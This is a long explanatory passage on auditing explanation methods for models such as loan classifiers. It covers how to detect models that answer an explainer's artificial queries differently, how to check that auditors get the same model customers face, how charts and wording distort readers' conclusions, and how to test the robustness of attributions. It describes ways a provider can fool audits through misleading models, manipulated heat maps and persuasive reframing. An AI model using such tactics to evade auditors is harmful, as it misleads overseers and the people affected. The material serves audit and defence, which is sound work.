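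They tested the correction on image classifiers that had been altered to produce a chosen heat map. Without the correction, the maps closely matched the chosen pattern, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. With it, the maps of the original and altered classifiers looked much alike. They also trained classifiers specifically to defeat the corrected explanations, but with considerably less success.

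How much computation the correction takes depends on the data. For simple images, the researchers could estimate the directions from each image's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the neighbours differed too much from one another, so the researchers had to train additional neural networks, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They expect the correction to be difficult and computationally intensive for larger photographs. The correction also requires the model's slopes, which an auditor usually can't get from a service that returns only "approved" or "refused".

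### Detecting unusual answers

Carmichael and Scheirer look for signs that a model treats an explainer's queries differently from real inputs. The auditor collects realistic data and records the model's decision on each case. For any query, she then finds the 15 most similar real cases and calculates

score = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

Here d_same is the distance to the neighbours that received the same decision as the query, and d_other is the distance to those that received a different one. The experiments used the largest distance in each group. Suppose the model refuses an invented applicant whose refused neighbours are up to 3 units away and whose approved neighbours are up to 1 unit away. The score is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, which is suspiciously low. If all 15 neighbours were also refused, the score is 1.

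The auditor then compares the scores of real inputs with those of the explainer's queries. The test statistic is essentially the difference between the two averages, and a large gap suggests a misleading model. The results were as follows, with two misleading models for two of the datasets:

| Dataset | LIME: honest | LIME: misleading | SHAP: honest | SHAP: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 and 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 and 0.25 |
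| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 and 0.12 |

Carmichael and Scheirer report that they caught every misleading model without flagging an honest one. With SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 achieves this, but with LIME the threshold has to be between 0.11 and 0.12. An auditor using LIME would flag the honest COMPAS model if she picked 0.10, and would miss both misleading models on Communities and Crime if she picked 0.13. She won't know the right threshold in advance, so the SHAP result is much more useful.

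An auditor can use the same scores to repair an explanation by discarding the explainer's low-scoring queries and generating new ones until she has enough. In all ten of Carmichael and Scheirer's tests with misleading models, this improved the match between the explanations' rankings and the features that the models really used, by 0.02 to 0.23. For LIME on German Credit, the match rose from 0.18 to 0.27, the same as for an honest model. In one test on Communities and Crime, the sensitive feature became more prominent in second place but did not reach first.

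Collecting realistic data may be expensive, though on COMPAS the scores were almost as accurate with a tenth of the data. Explaining every test case took millions of queries, which is a bigger problem because a company may charge for each one or notice the audit. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test models that mislead only occasionally, and they cite research suggesting that such models can be hard to detect.

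### Comparing the auditor's answers with customers' answers

These checks don't help if the bank gives the auditor access to one model and uses another for its customers. To test for this, she can collect decisions that real applicants received, submit the same applications to the model she was given and compare the results. If the two models disagree on 2% of applicants, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch in 149 randomly chosen applications, since 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95. The expert in CK's case similarly asked for the scores that the same rule had given other people.

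A mismatch doesn't prove deception, because the bank may have updated its model in the meantime. The auditor therefore needs the date and model version of each decision. She also needs the exact data the bank used, which applicants may not have.

This comparison can't detect a model that behaves oddly only on artificial inputs, because the resubmitted applications are real and get the usual answers. The auditor needs both this comparison and a check on the explainer's queries.

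Sometimes an auditor can see only the results that customers see. Journalists at The Markup, a news organisation, investigated Amazon's product rankings with data they had collected from its website. They couldn't query the ranking system, so they trained a model to imitate it and explained the imitation with SHAP. Rawal and colleagues repeated the analysis with five imitations, which were 69% to 72% accurate. "Brand is Amazon" was the most important feature in all five, but the ranking of the features below it varied. Amazon could therefore have blamed any finding about those other features on the choice of imitation.

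Rule of Thumb also ranked Amazon's own brands first, and often put "sold by Amazon" second. Rawal and colleagues present the second result as an insight the imitations missed. But two of their imitations, both simple logistic regressions, also gave "sold by Amazon" the second-largest weight. Rule of Thumb fits a formula to the recorded outputs too, so it isn't as different from an imitation as they suggest. Its advantage is that it fixes the form of the formula in advance, which leaves less room to pick a convenient one.

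### What each level of access can rule out

| The auditor has | She can rule out | She can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Only the supplied explanations | Explanations that contradict the decision or one another | A consistent but false account |
| Queries | False statements about what would change a decision, for every case she tries | A different model for customers, or odd behaviour on inputs she hasn't tried |
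| The model's weights | Answers that change because the bank recognises an audit | That the bank uses other weights for customers, or picked this model for its explanations |
| Training data and code as well | Errors in the explanation software, a skewed background sample, or a result that accurate models rarely give | Trial models that the bank never recorded |

If the auditor has the weights, she can run the model on her own computer, where the bank can't see or limit her queries. She can also calculate slopes and apply the correction that Anders and colleagues propose. She still has to compare the model's results with the decisions customers received to confirm that the bank gave her the right model.

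*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than queries. With queries alone, they can find only the failures their tests happen to trigger, and they can't study a system's parts separately. Access to the weights lets them search for failures more systematically and study the model's internal workings directly. Documentation, data and code let them examine how the developer built and tested the system.

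The main objection to giving auditors access to weights and code is that they are valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors legally bound to confidentiality could work on the company's premises, or through an interface that lets them run calculations on the weights without copying them. These arrangements would reduce the risk of leaks more than the cost of an audit, because the auditor still needs expertise and computing power to learn anything from a large network's weights.

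The law doesn't always grant types of access in the order the table lists them. Rawal and colleagues read Article 74(12) of the AI Act as giving the national authorities that supervise high-risk systems access to training, validation and testing data, but normally no right to submit new inputs to the model. On their reading, Article 74(13) adds access to source code only in limited circumstances, for example when other testing has proved insufficient. An authority could therefore have the training data and still be unable to run SHAP on the model.

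### Proving which model produced an explanation

An auditor can use cryptography to check an explanation without seeing the weights. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the bank first publishes a *commitment*, a kind of digital fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each explanation, the bank sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that it ran the stated calculation on the committed model but discloses nothing else about the weights. If every applicant and the auditor check their proofs against the same commitment, the bank can't secretly use a different model for the audit.

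The researchers built this for versions of LIME and tested it on small neural networks and random forests. For the neural networks with standard LIME, a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, which is practical for a single disputed loan. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 100,000 letters would take one machine about 104 days, and a much larger model would need far more computing per proof.

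A valid proof shows that the bank calculated the explanation correctly, but a correct LIME calculation on a misleading model still gives a misleading explanation. The auditor would also have to check the committed model's answers to LIME's artificial queries, which is harder because the proof hides the model's weights.

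## How display and wording change what readers conclude

A cryptographic proof can show that the bank calculated an attribution correctly, but the applicant usually sees only a chart or a few sentences based on that attribution. The bank decides how many factors to list and how to group and describe them. These choices can change her conclusion even when every number is right.

### Splitting and grouping features

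Suppose the bank's model calculates a risk score from fourteen features: income, debt, age, job and ten variables derived from the applicant's postcode, such as local house prices. For one refused applicant, income raises the score by 0.20, debt by 0.12, age by 0.08 and job by 0.05. Each of the ten postcode variables raises it by 0.04.

If the bank ranks the ten postcode variables separately, they all come below the other four features, so a letter that lists the top four factors won't mention postcode. If the bank adds their contributions together, postcode contributes 0.40, which is twice as much as income and nearly half of the total of 0.85.

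*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes adding the attributions as the natural way to score a group of features, provided that the groups don't overlap and together cover every feature. The alternative is to treat the group, such as all the postcode variables, as one feature and calculate its Shapley value directly. *groupShapley* (2021) proves that the two methods agree under certain conditions, but they can differ when features interact. Suppose a model adds 1 point of risk only if income and two postcode variables are all unfavourable. Each of the three gets ⅓, so postcode gets ⅔ in total, twice as much as income. If the software treats postcode as one feature, postcode and income get ½ each.

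Grouping can also hide a feature. The bank could combine postcode with income and debt under the heading "financial circumstances", with a contribution of 0.72, and the explanation would no longer mention postcode. If five postcode variables each raised the score by 0.04 and five each lowered it by 0.04, the bank could add them together and truthfully report that postcode had no net effect.

One defensible rule is one entry for each piece of information the bank originally collected. *groupShapley* recommends something similar for models that build many variables from a few sources. The applicant gave the bank one postcode, so the postcode would get one entry.

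### Signs, scales and colours

In the original loan example, the declined applicant's attributions relative to the average applicant were +2 for income and −3 for debt. A chart that shows only their sizes has bars of 2 for income and 3 for debt. She would probably conclude that both counted against her, when her income helped.

The scale of a bar chart also affects how large an attribution looks. If the longest bar always fills the width of the chart, an attribution of −0.3 in one chart can look as serious as one of −3 in another. If the axis starts at 0.15 instead of zero, bars for 0.20 and 0.18 have lengths of 0.05 and 0.03, so the first looks about 67% larger than the second when it is only about 11% larger.

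Heat maps involve the same choices. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows its maps both with absolute values and with separate colours for positive and negative importance. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) includes a recipe that takes the absolute values, adds up the three colour channels, caps the sums at the 99th percentile and rescales them to between 0 and 1. This recipe gives the pixel in the earlier example, with channel attributions of +3, −3 and 0, a value of 6 before capping.

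Capping a map's values at the 99th percentile makes the strongest 1% of pixels equally bright. Suppose the 99th percentile is 5 and a single pixel has the highest value, 50. A pixel with a value of 5 would appear at a tenth of full brightness without the cap, but at full brightness with it. The cap is often sensible because one extreme pixel would otherwise make the rest of the map almost black, but it also hides how much that pixel stands out.

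Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether a saliency map matched an object in a photograph, and varied the map's style (a solid mask, contour lines or continuous colours) and the range of values it displayed. The style significantly affected people's answers. People were also more likely to accept a map that covered too much than one that covered too little, so a provider may be able to make a map more convincing by colouring more pixels. The experiment did not measure whether people trusted the model.

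The usual rainbow colours can also distract readers by clashing with the photograph and leaving unimportant regions visible. For this reason, *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) blurred the image instead in some conditions.

### Choosing the examples

A provider that presents a few explained decisions also chooses which ones readers see. Suppose postcode is the leading factor in 15% of a bank's refusals. If the bank picks the examples, it can easily leave all of these refusals out. Even a random sample of five refusals has a 44% chance of including none of them (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). With a sample of twenty, the chance falls to about 4%.

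Some examples are much more revealing than others. For a study of loan explanations, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) searched a dataset for a man and a woman who matched on every feature except sex but received different decisions from the model. Such a pair shows readers that sex can change the model's decision, which a hundred ordinary refusals might not show. A bank that selects its own examples has little reason to look for one.

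### Eight kinds of Shapley value in one fixed layout

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a study by the fraud-detection software company Feedzai and the University of Porto, tested whether the choice of Shapley value matters to people who review risky cases. It compared eight variants, which differ in how they fill in absent features. The 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, two on credit and one each on maternal health, income and card fraud. The researchers assigned explanations at random and showed some cases without any.

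Participants always saw the same layout, which showed the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, and short automatically generated sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look up the raw data. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. The experiment varied the content of the explanation but not its presentation, so it can't show whether a different chart would have worked better.

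The table gives the main results, with accuracy, confidence and clarity shown as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.5 means that the odds of a correct decision, a higher confidence rating or a "clear" rating were 50% higher. The baseline is no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and the average explanation for clarity. Time is a multiple of the median review time without an explanation.

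| Absent features filled with | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 1.16 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| Values from other cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Values from other cases, each drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 1.06 |
| Values that fit the known ones (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 1.05 |
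| Values from counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Values from cases with chosen outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 1.04 |

No variant reliably changed accuracy. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the odds ratios would correspond to accuracies between about 75% and 83%. But the estimates are imprecise. The highest odds ratio was 1.19, and its standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit remains possible. No variant shortened the typical review, and explanations based on zeros lengthened it by 16%. The professional analysts were about 12% faster than the other participants but no more accurate.

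Confidence rose substantially with three of the eight variants, which used average values, conditional values and counterfactuals. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations consistently increased confidence, which is too strong for the other five. They warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, because confidence rose and accuracy did not. Their concern is reasonable, but this pattern is only indirect evidence that people followed the model when it was wrong.

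Two of the three variants were also computed inaccurately. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values. The network's top feature matched that of a slower, more precise calculation only 63% of the time on average for conditional values, and only 53% for counterfactuals. These two variants had the largest effects on confidence, so readers may have gained confidence from explanations that often named the wrong leading factor, even by the method's own definition.

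Standard quality scores did not predict which explanations people found clear or which made them confident. Explanations based on zeros did best on a deletion test, which removes the supposedly important features and checks how the model responds, but participants found them the most confusing. Participants were less confident with explanations that concentrated the attribution on a few features, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to use. The fixed layout may partly explain this, because the researchers scored the full explanation but participants saw only four bars. The study did not establish which scores predict better decisions, and it could show little about this because accuracy did not differ reliably between the variants.

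### When the presentation changes and the model doesn't

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested how much the choice of features in an explanation affects trust. The researchers built a model that recommends whether to release defendants on bail. The model used race and gender, which the law students in the study had unanimously rejected as factors, but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates, which the students most wanted it to consider.

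The researchers then created three sets of rules that imitated the model, with fidelities between 97% and 99%. Each of 41 law students saw either the model itself or one of the imitations, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
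| Rules with none of these four features | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people, but the difference between 10% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The experiment changed the rules themselves, not just their layout, so it is closer to the fairwashed surrogates described earlier than to a badly scaled chart.

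Kaufman and colleagues came closer to changing the display alone. They surveyed 818 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, about a loan model that strongly favoured men. Six surveys used charts from popular explanation tools, with the same feature order and contribution values for each applicant. People understood the model best with LIME's bar charts. They trusted it least with one of SHAP's charts and most with a set of graphs from which they had to work out each feature's importance themselves.

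Those charts differed in many ways at once, so the researchers also ran controlled comparisons. Adding explicit values to the graphs raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The fall in trust was appropriate for this model, because readers could see its bias better.

In another comparison, one group saw a simplified chart and another saw a version with extra graphs that appeared when they hovered over a feature. The model was equally biased in both, and comprehension was almost the same, but the group with the extra graphs perceived less bias, by 0.27, and trusted the model more, by 0.20. Self-interest had a much larger effect. Trust was 1.26 higher when people expected the model to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them.

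### Turning numbers into prose

With the fourteen-feature model, the bank could truthfully write either "Your income was the most important single factor" or "Your postcode accounted for nearly half of the increase in your risk score". A sentence can also leave out the direction of an effect. A reader of "Age value of 70 is high" cannot tell whether being 70 raised or lowered the risk.

Providers can now have language models write such sentences. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven explanation charts, with and without text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01, also on a five-point scale. Both ratings rose for all seven charts.

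The researchers asked participants whether they understood but didn't test their understanding. The text also described the charts' benefits, because the researchers had instructed the language model to end with how the chart helps users and to mention any improvements in accuracy. Next to a heat map of a circuit board, for example, participants read that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Some of the extra trust may have come from claims like this one, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the explanation of the chart.

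Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether prose explanations based on SHAP values help judges assess forecasts of a household's electricity use. The judges were language models, not people. Over 2,730 judgments and five tasks, the explanations never significantly improved accuracy. In one task, the judges were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with one and 45.8% with one about a different week. Their average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 out of 5, respectively. Explanations about the wrong week therefore also raised confidence, although the evidence for that effect was borderline.

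In the last task, the researchers corrupted some of the input data and asked whether each forecast was reliable. With the prose, the judges detected 15% of the unreliable forecasts, down from 30%, and accepted 98% of the sound ones, up from 95%. The prose seems to have made them more willing to accept any forecast. This result doesn't show how human readers behave, since they might respond differently, but it is a reason to test them.

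A provider could also change the wording deliberately. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) describes this as an attack in which someone reframes an explanation to distort users' trust without changing the model's predictions.

### Telling a fair summary from a misleading one

A bank could reply that every explanation leaves something out. Feedzai's fraud model has 54 features, and a chart with 54 bars would help few people. The Court of Justice of the European Union also requires an explanation to be concise and intelligible. An omission in a letter is therefore not evidence that the letter misleads.

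A summary is more likely to mislead if the reader cannot recover the information it omits and if that information would change her conclusion. If the ten postcode variables contributed 0.001 each, or 0.01 in total, leaving them out would change almost no one's conclusion. But they contribute 0.04 each, or 0.4 in total, which is more than any other factor. An applicant who suspects that the bank penalises her neighbourhood would draw the wrong conclusion from a letter that lists only income, debt, age and job.

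If the letter gave the total of 0.85, she could see that the four listed factors add up to only 0.45 and that 0.40 is missing, but not that all of it comes from her postcode. Adding the sentence "The remaining 0.40 comes from information about your postcode" would fix this and still keep the letter short, so the need to simplify does not justify the omission.

The answers depend on what the reader wants to know. Postcode may matter little to an applicant who only wants to get a loan next year, but may be the most important fact for one who wants to contest the refusal. The bank can't know which she intends, and the GDPR explanation is mainly meant to help her contest the decision, so the letter should include what she needs to do that.

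The summary in the bail experiment fails on both counts. Students who saw rules that left out race and gender could not discover that the model used both, and knowing this would probably have changed most of their answers. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore the model through an interactive tool, which could show how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that access to the missing information can undo much of the summary's effect.

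Giving readers access to all the information may not be enough for them to notice bias. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, the chart that made bias harder to notice contained more information than the other chart. Similarly, a bank that publishes all its attributions in a long appendix could claim that nothing is hidden, even if hardly any applicant would find the ten postcode variables and add them up.

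An auditor can test this by giving some readers the bank's letter and others a version that plainly states the effect of postcode, then asking both groups what led to the refusal and whether they would contest it. If their answers differ substantially, the letter omits something that matters. She should also check the answers against what the model does, because the studies of prose and of Shapley values give little reason to accept readers' confidence or feeling of understanding as a substitute for this check.

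## Testing whether an explanation is robust

*Robustness* is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under changes that should not matter. If rounding an applicant's income to the nearest 100 euros would have changed the reasons in her letter, she can understand the letter perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion. To test robustness, an auditor changes one thing, keeps the rest the same and compares the explanations.

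### Four things to change

| What changes | What stays the same | What the auditor compares | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Model, technique, settings, seed | Explanations of nearly identical cases | Readers can't apply the explanation to similar cases |
| The settings | Model, input, technique, seed | Explanations under equally defensible settings | The conclusion depends on the provider's choice |
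| The random seed | Model, input, technique, settings | Repeated runs | Random error is large enough to change the conclusion |
| The trained model | Input, training data, technique, settings | Explanations of retrained models with similar accuracy | The conclusion may hold for one model only |

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) say in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of mathematical definitions, that an explanation should ideally not depend on its settings, including the baseline. That is too strict, because changing the baseline changes the question the explanation answers. The requirement is reasonable for settings that don't change the question, such as the number of samples or the number of steps that integrated gradients takes along its path.

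The seed test is the simplest of the four, and SHAP often failed it in the reruns described earlier. A failure after retraining is harder to interpret, because equally accurate models may really rely on different features, as the formulas for the two-district town did. Comparing a reported explanation with those of many accurate models extends the retraining test. Explanations may also depend on less obvious modelling choices, such as how developers measure the distance between data points. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) warns that explanations based on different distance measures may not be interchangeable, even if performance is similar, and recommends reporting which measure was used.

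### Measuring sensitivity to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure based on *Lipschitz continuity*, a limit on how fast a function can change:

L(x) = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

E(x) is the list of attributions for input x, the double bars mean straight-line distance, and ε is the largest change the auditor allows. L is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input.

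In the loan formula, 2 × income − 3 × debt, an extra 0.1 of debt changes the SHAP value for debt by 0.3, a ratio of 3. The same change in income gives a ratio of 2. Changing both at once never gives a ratio above 3, so L is 3. Vanilla Gradient returns 2 and −3 for every applicant, so its L is 0. Both methods describe the formula exactly. If the bank recorded amounts in thousands of euros instead of tens of thousands, L for SHAP would fall to 0.3, although the applicant and the model would be the same.

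No single pass mark therefore works in every case. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept this and use the measure only to compare methods, but the loan example shows that comparisons can also mislead if the methods answer different questions. Agarwal and colleagues (2022, reviewed by Subhash and colleagues) use percentage changes to put methods on a common scale, but a change in an attribution from 0.001 to 0.002 then counts as much as a change from 1 to 2.

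In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments, methods that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME, were generally less stable than gradient-based methods. Part of this instability may be random error. If two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.1, and the auditor compares inputs only 0.001 apart, the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input is about 100 even for a smooth model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't say whether they fixed the random seed, so their results don't show how much of the instability is random error.

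### When the model's own output changes

An explanation should change if the decision it explains has changed. Suppose an applicant has a debt of 2 and an income of 5.99, so she scores 5.98 and the bank refuses her. With an income of 6.00, she would have scored 6 and been approved. Compared with the average approved applicant, who has an income of 7 and a debt of 2, the refusal gets an attribution of −1 for income and 0 for debt. The approval gets 0 for both. The explanation has changed by 1 for an input change of 0.01, a ratio of 100, yet both explanations are correct. A method that gave both applicants the same explanation would do better on the test but would be wrong about at least one of them.

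Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, therefore count two inputs as similar only if the model's outputs are also close:

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

F is the model's raw score for the predicted class, and δ and ρ are limits that the tester sets. Their robustness measure is the average distance between the explanations of such inputs. To find the inputs, they trained a separate image generator for each picture.

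One study compared explanation methods on well-trained and badly trained image classifiers. An older measure, which ignores changes in the score as long as the predicted class stays the same, ranked integrated gradients last on a well-trained classifier of small photographs and fourth on a badly trained one. The researchers' own measure ranked the methods in the same order for both, which they take as evidence that it evaluates the method and not the model.

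A constant order is weak evidence that the order is right, because the formula doesn't put the methods on a common scale. A method that returns small numbers may look robust on every model. The output condition was also loose. In the examples shown, δ was 5, and an increase of 5 in one class's raw score multiplies its odds by about 148 if the other scores stay the same. The principle is sound, but an auditor needs a much tighter limit.

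### Heat maps that change while the prediction stays the same

Some early experiments did hold the output nearly constant. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered photographs too slightly for people to notice. The classifier still predicted the same class, but the heat maps from three attribution methods moved to different parts of the image. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made one photograph's heat map closely resemble another's. This worked for six explanation methods, while the classifier's outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

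The researchers in these experiments searched for the worst case, which is the right test if someone with an interest in the explanation also supplies the image. A worst-case search doesn't measure how often explanations change by accident. Adding random noise is a better test of that. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added it to an image of a handwritten digit, the explanations still varied considerably, although the predicted probability barely changed.

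Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to the model's *curvature*. A contour line joins inputs that get the same output, and the gradient at any point is at right angles to that line. The more sharply the line bends, the more a small step along it turns the gradient, even though the output stays the same. They prove that the change in direction is at most the largest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along the contour.

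Suppose a lender's risk score is the larger of two warning signs, late payments and overdrafts. An applicant has 5.00 for late payments and 5.01 for overdrafts, so her risk score is 5.01. The score's slope is 0 for late payments and 1 for overdrafts. If her late payments rise to 5.02, her score rises by only 0.01, but the slopes swap to 1 and 0 because the score has a kink where the two signs are equal. Many neural networks have large numbers of these kinks because they are built from ReLU, a function that has one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accordingly notes that raw gradients lack Lipschitz stability in practice.

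*Smoothing* rounds off the kinks, as SmoothGrad does by averaging. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, SmoothGrad gives late payments 0.47 and overdrafts 0.53 before the change, and the reverse after it. Dombrowski and colleagues replace the kinks with curves while they calculate the explanation. This takes one calculation, whereas SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50. Both techniques largely restored the original heat maps of manipulated images. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, but this proved substantially harder.

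### Changing the training instead of the explanation

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) studied how training affects curvature in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They found that a higher learning rate, which makes training change the model in larger steps, can make gradient-based explanations more robust with almost no extra computation. The table shows some of their results for an image classifier with ten classes. Sensitivity is the largest change they could find in a heat map's direction, with a penalty for changing the model's output. It can reach about 2.

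| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Penalty for steep slopes, about four times the training time | 84% | 0.11 |
| Smoother functions swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |

The last model has perfectly robust explanations and guesses at random, so a robustness score means little without the model's accuracy.

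The benefit often doesn't extend to explanations based on *attention*, the weights with which a transformer network combines parts of its input. These weights add up to 1, and a higher learning rate can let them concentrate on a few parts, so that a small input change can shift them more. An auditor can't assume that a model trained for stable gradients also has stable attention maps.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, studied adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. This training made heat maps more stable against noise added to the images. But it worsened their relative output stability, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the output. On small colour photographs, the Vanilla Gradient score rose from 2.33 to 2.55, where lower is better. Adding smoothing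 inside the network reduced it to 2.54. Across three datasets and two explanation methods, smoothing always improved the score compared with adversarial training alone, but never restored it to the ordinary model's level.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. This measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the output, and adversarial training makes the output change less. The ratio can therefore rise even if the explanation also changes less.

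### Uncertainty intervals

For methods that use random samples, a provider can report how uncertain each attribution is. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) treats the model's outputs near an input as a linear formula plus random error. Under that assumption, it calculates a range that contains each coefficient with 95% probability.

In the earlier LIME example, two features had true coefficients of 0.30 and 0.25, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.10 with 100 altered copies. If the estimates equal the true values, the intervals are roughly 0.10 to 0.50 and 0.05 to 0.45, which overlap too much to rank one feature above the other. With 10,000 copies, the intervals shrink to 0.28–0.32 and 0.23–0.27, and the order is clear. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many copies. Slack and colleagues have a method for estimating in advance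 how many copies are needed. For images of one handwritten digit, the number ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter levels of certainty.

The intervals were tested by calculating them from 100 copies and counting how often they contained the value that the same method gave with 10,000. They did so 91% to 97% of the time for LIME and 88% to 98% for SHAP, close to the intended 95%.

This check treats the method's own long-run answer as the truth. In the earlier age example, LIME's coefficient was positive with a narrow kernel and negative with a wide one. With enough copies, each answer would have a narrow interval that excludes the other, because the intervals measure sampling error and not the effect of the choice of settings. Slack and colleagues also report how well the linear formula fits, which can show when the approximation is poor. They acknowledge that their method may still fail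 on highly nonlinear models and on models built to mislead LIME and SHAP.

### Guarantees of stability

Tests on a sample of inputs can miss the worst one, so some researchers instead prove limits on how fast an explanation can change as the input changes. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME have such a limit, which makes them Lipschitz continuous. The limit is proportional to the model's steepest slope divided by the amount of noise, so doubling the noise halves it, and it doesn't depend on the number of features. The proof applies to the exact average over all possible noise, but software that averages 50 noisy copies of the input adds random error. The limit can also be too loose to be useful if the model is very steep somewhere.

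*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers a guarantee that no change to the image shorter than a fixed radius will alter the certified heat map. The length of a change is its straight-line distance, which is a poor guide to what people notice. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, brightening every value by 1/255 would be invisible but has a length of about 1.5. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 creates a bright dot but has a length of only 1, so a radius of 1.2 would cover the dot and not the invisible brightening.

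### Robust explanations can be wrong

A bank could send every refused applicant a letter that blames their income. The letter would stay the same if the applicant's data changed slightly, the random seed changed or the model was retrained, so it would pass every such test. Its L is 0, and so is the L of Vanilla Gradient on the loan formula, where Vanilla Gradient gives the correct slopes, so no stability guarantee can distinguish the letter from a correct explanation.

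Making an explanation more robust can make it less faithful. Suppose another applicant has 5 for late payments and 6 for overdrafts, and her risk score is again the larger of the two. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 correctly gives all the weight to overdrafts. With a noise level of 5, it gives 0.44 to late payments and 0.56 to overdrafts. This explanation is much more stable, but it suggests that the two matter almost equally, even though her late payments would have to rise by more than one point to affect her score.

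Kiourti and colleagues found a similar pattern. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest faithfulness score, while integrated gradients was less robust and more faithful. However, their faithfulness test replaces pixels with baseline values, and Han and colleagues' life-expectancy experiment showed that such tests can favour methods that also measure contributions from a baseline. SmoothGrad doesn't measure these, which may explain part of its low score.

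Stability and faithfulness don't always conflict. Subhash and colleagues cite research in which averaging nearby explanations made them both more stable and more faithful, which is plausible when raw gradients contain a lot of noise. A conflict is unavoidable only where the model's output changes quickly between similar inputs, because a faithful explanation then has to change quickly too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest choosing between the two according to the explanation's purpose. An engineer looking for a bug needs to see the model's erratic behaviour, while a scientist studying the subject behind the data may prefer an explanation that is more stable than the model. An applicant contesting a refusal is closer to the engineer, since she wants to know what the model did with her data.

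### How a provider can steer the test

A provider that wants a good robustness result has many of the same choices as one that wants a convenient explanation.

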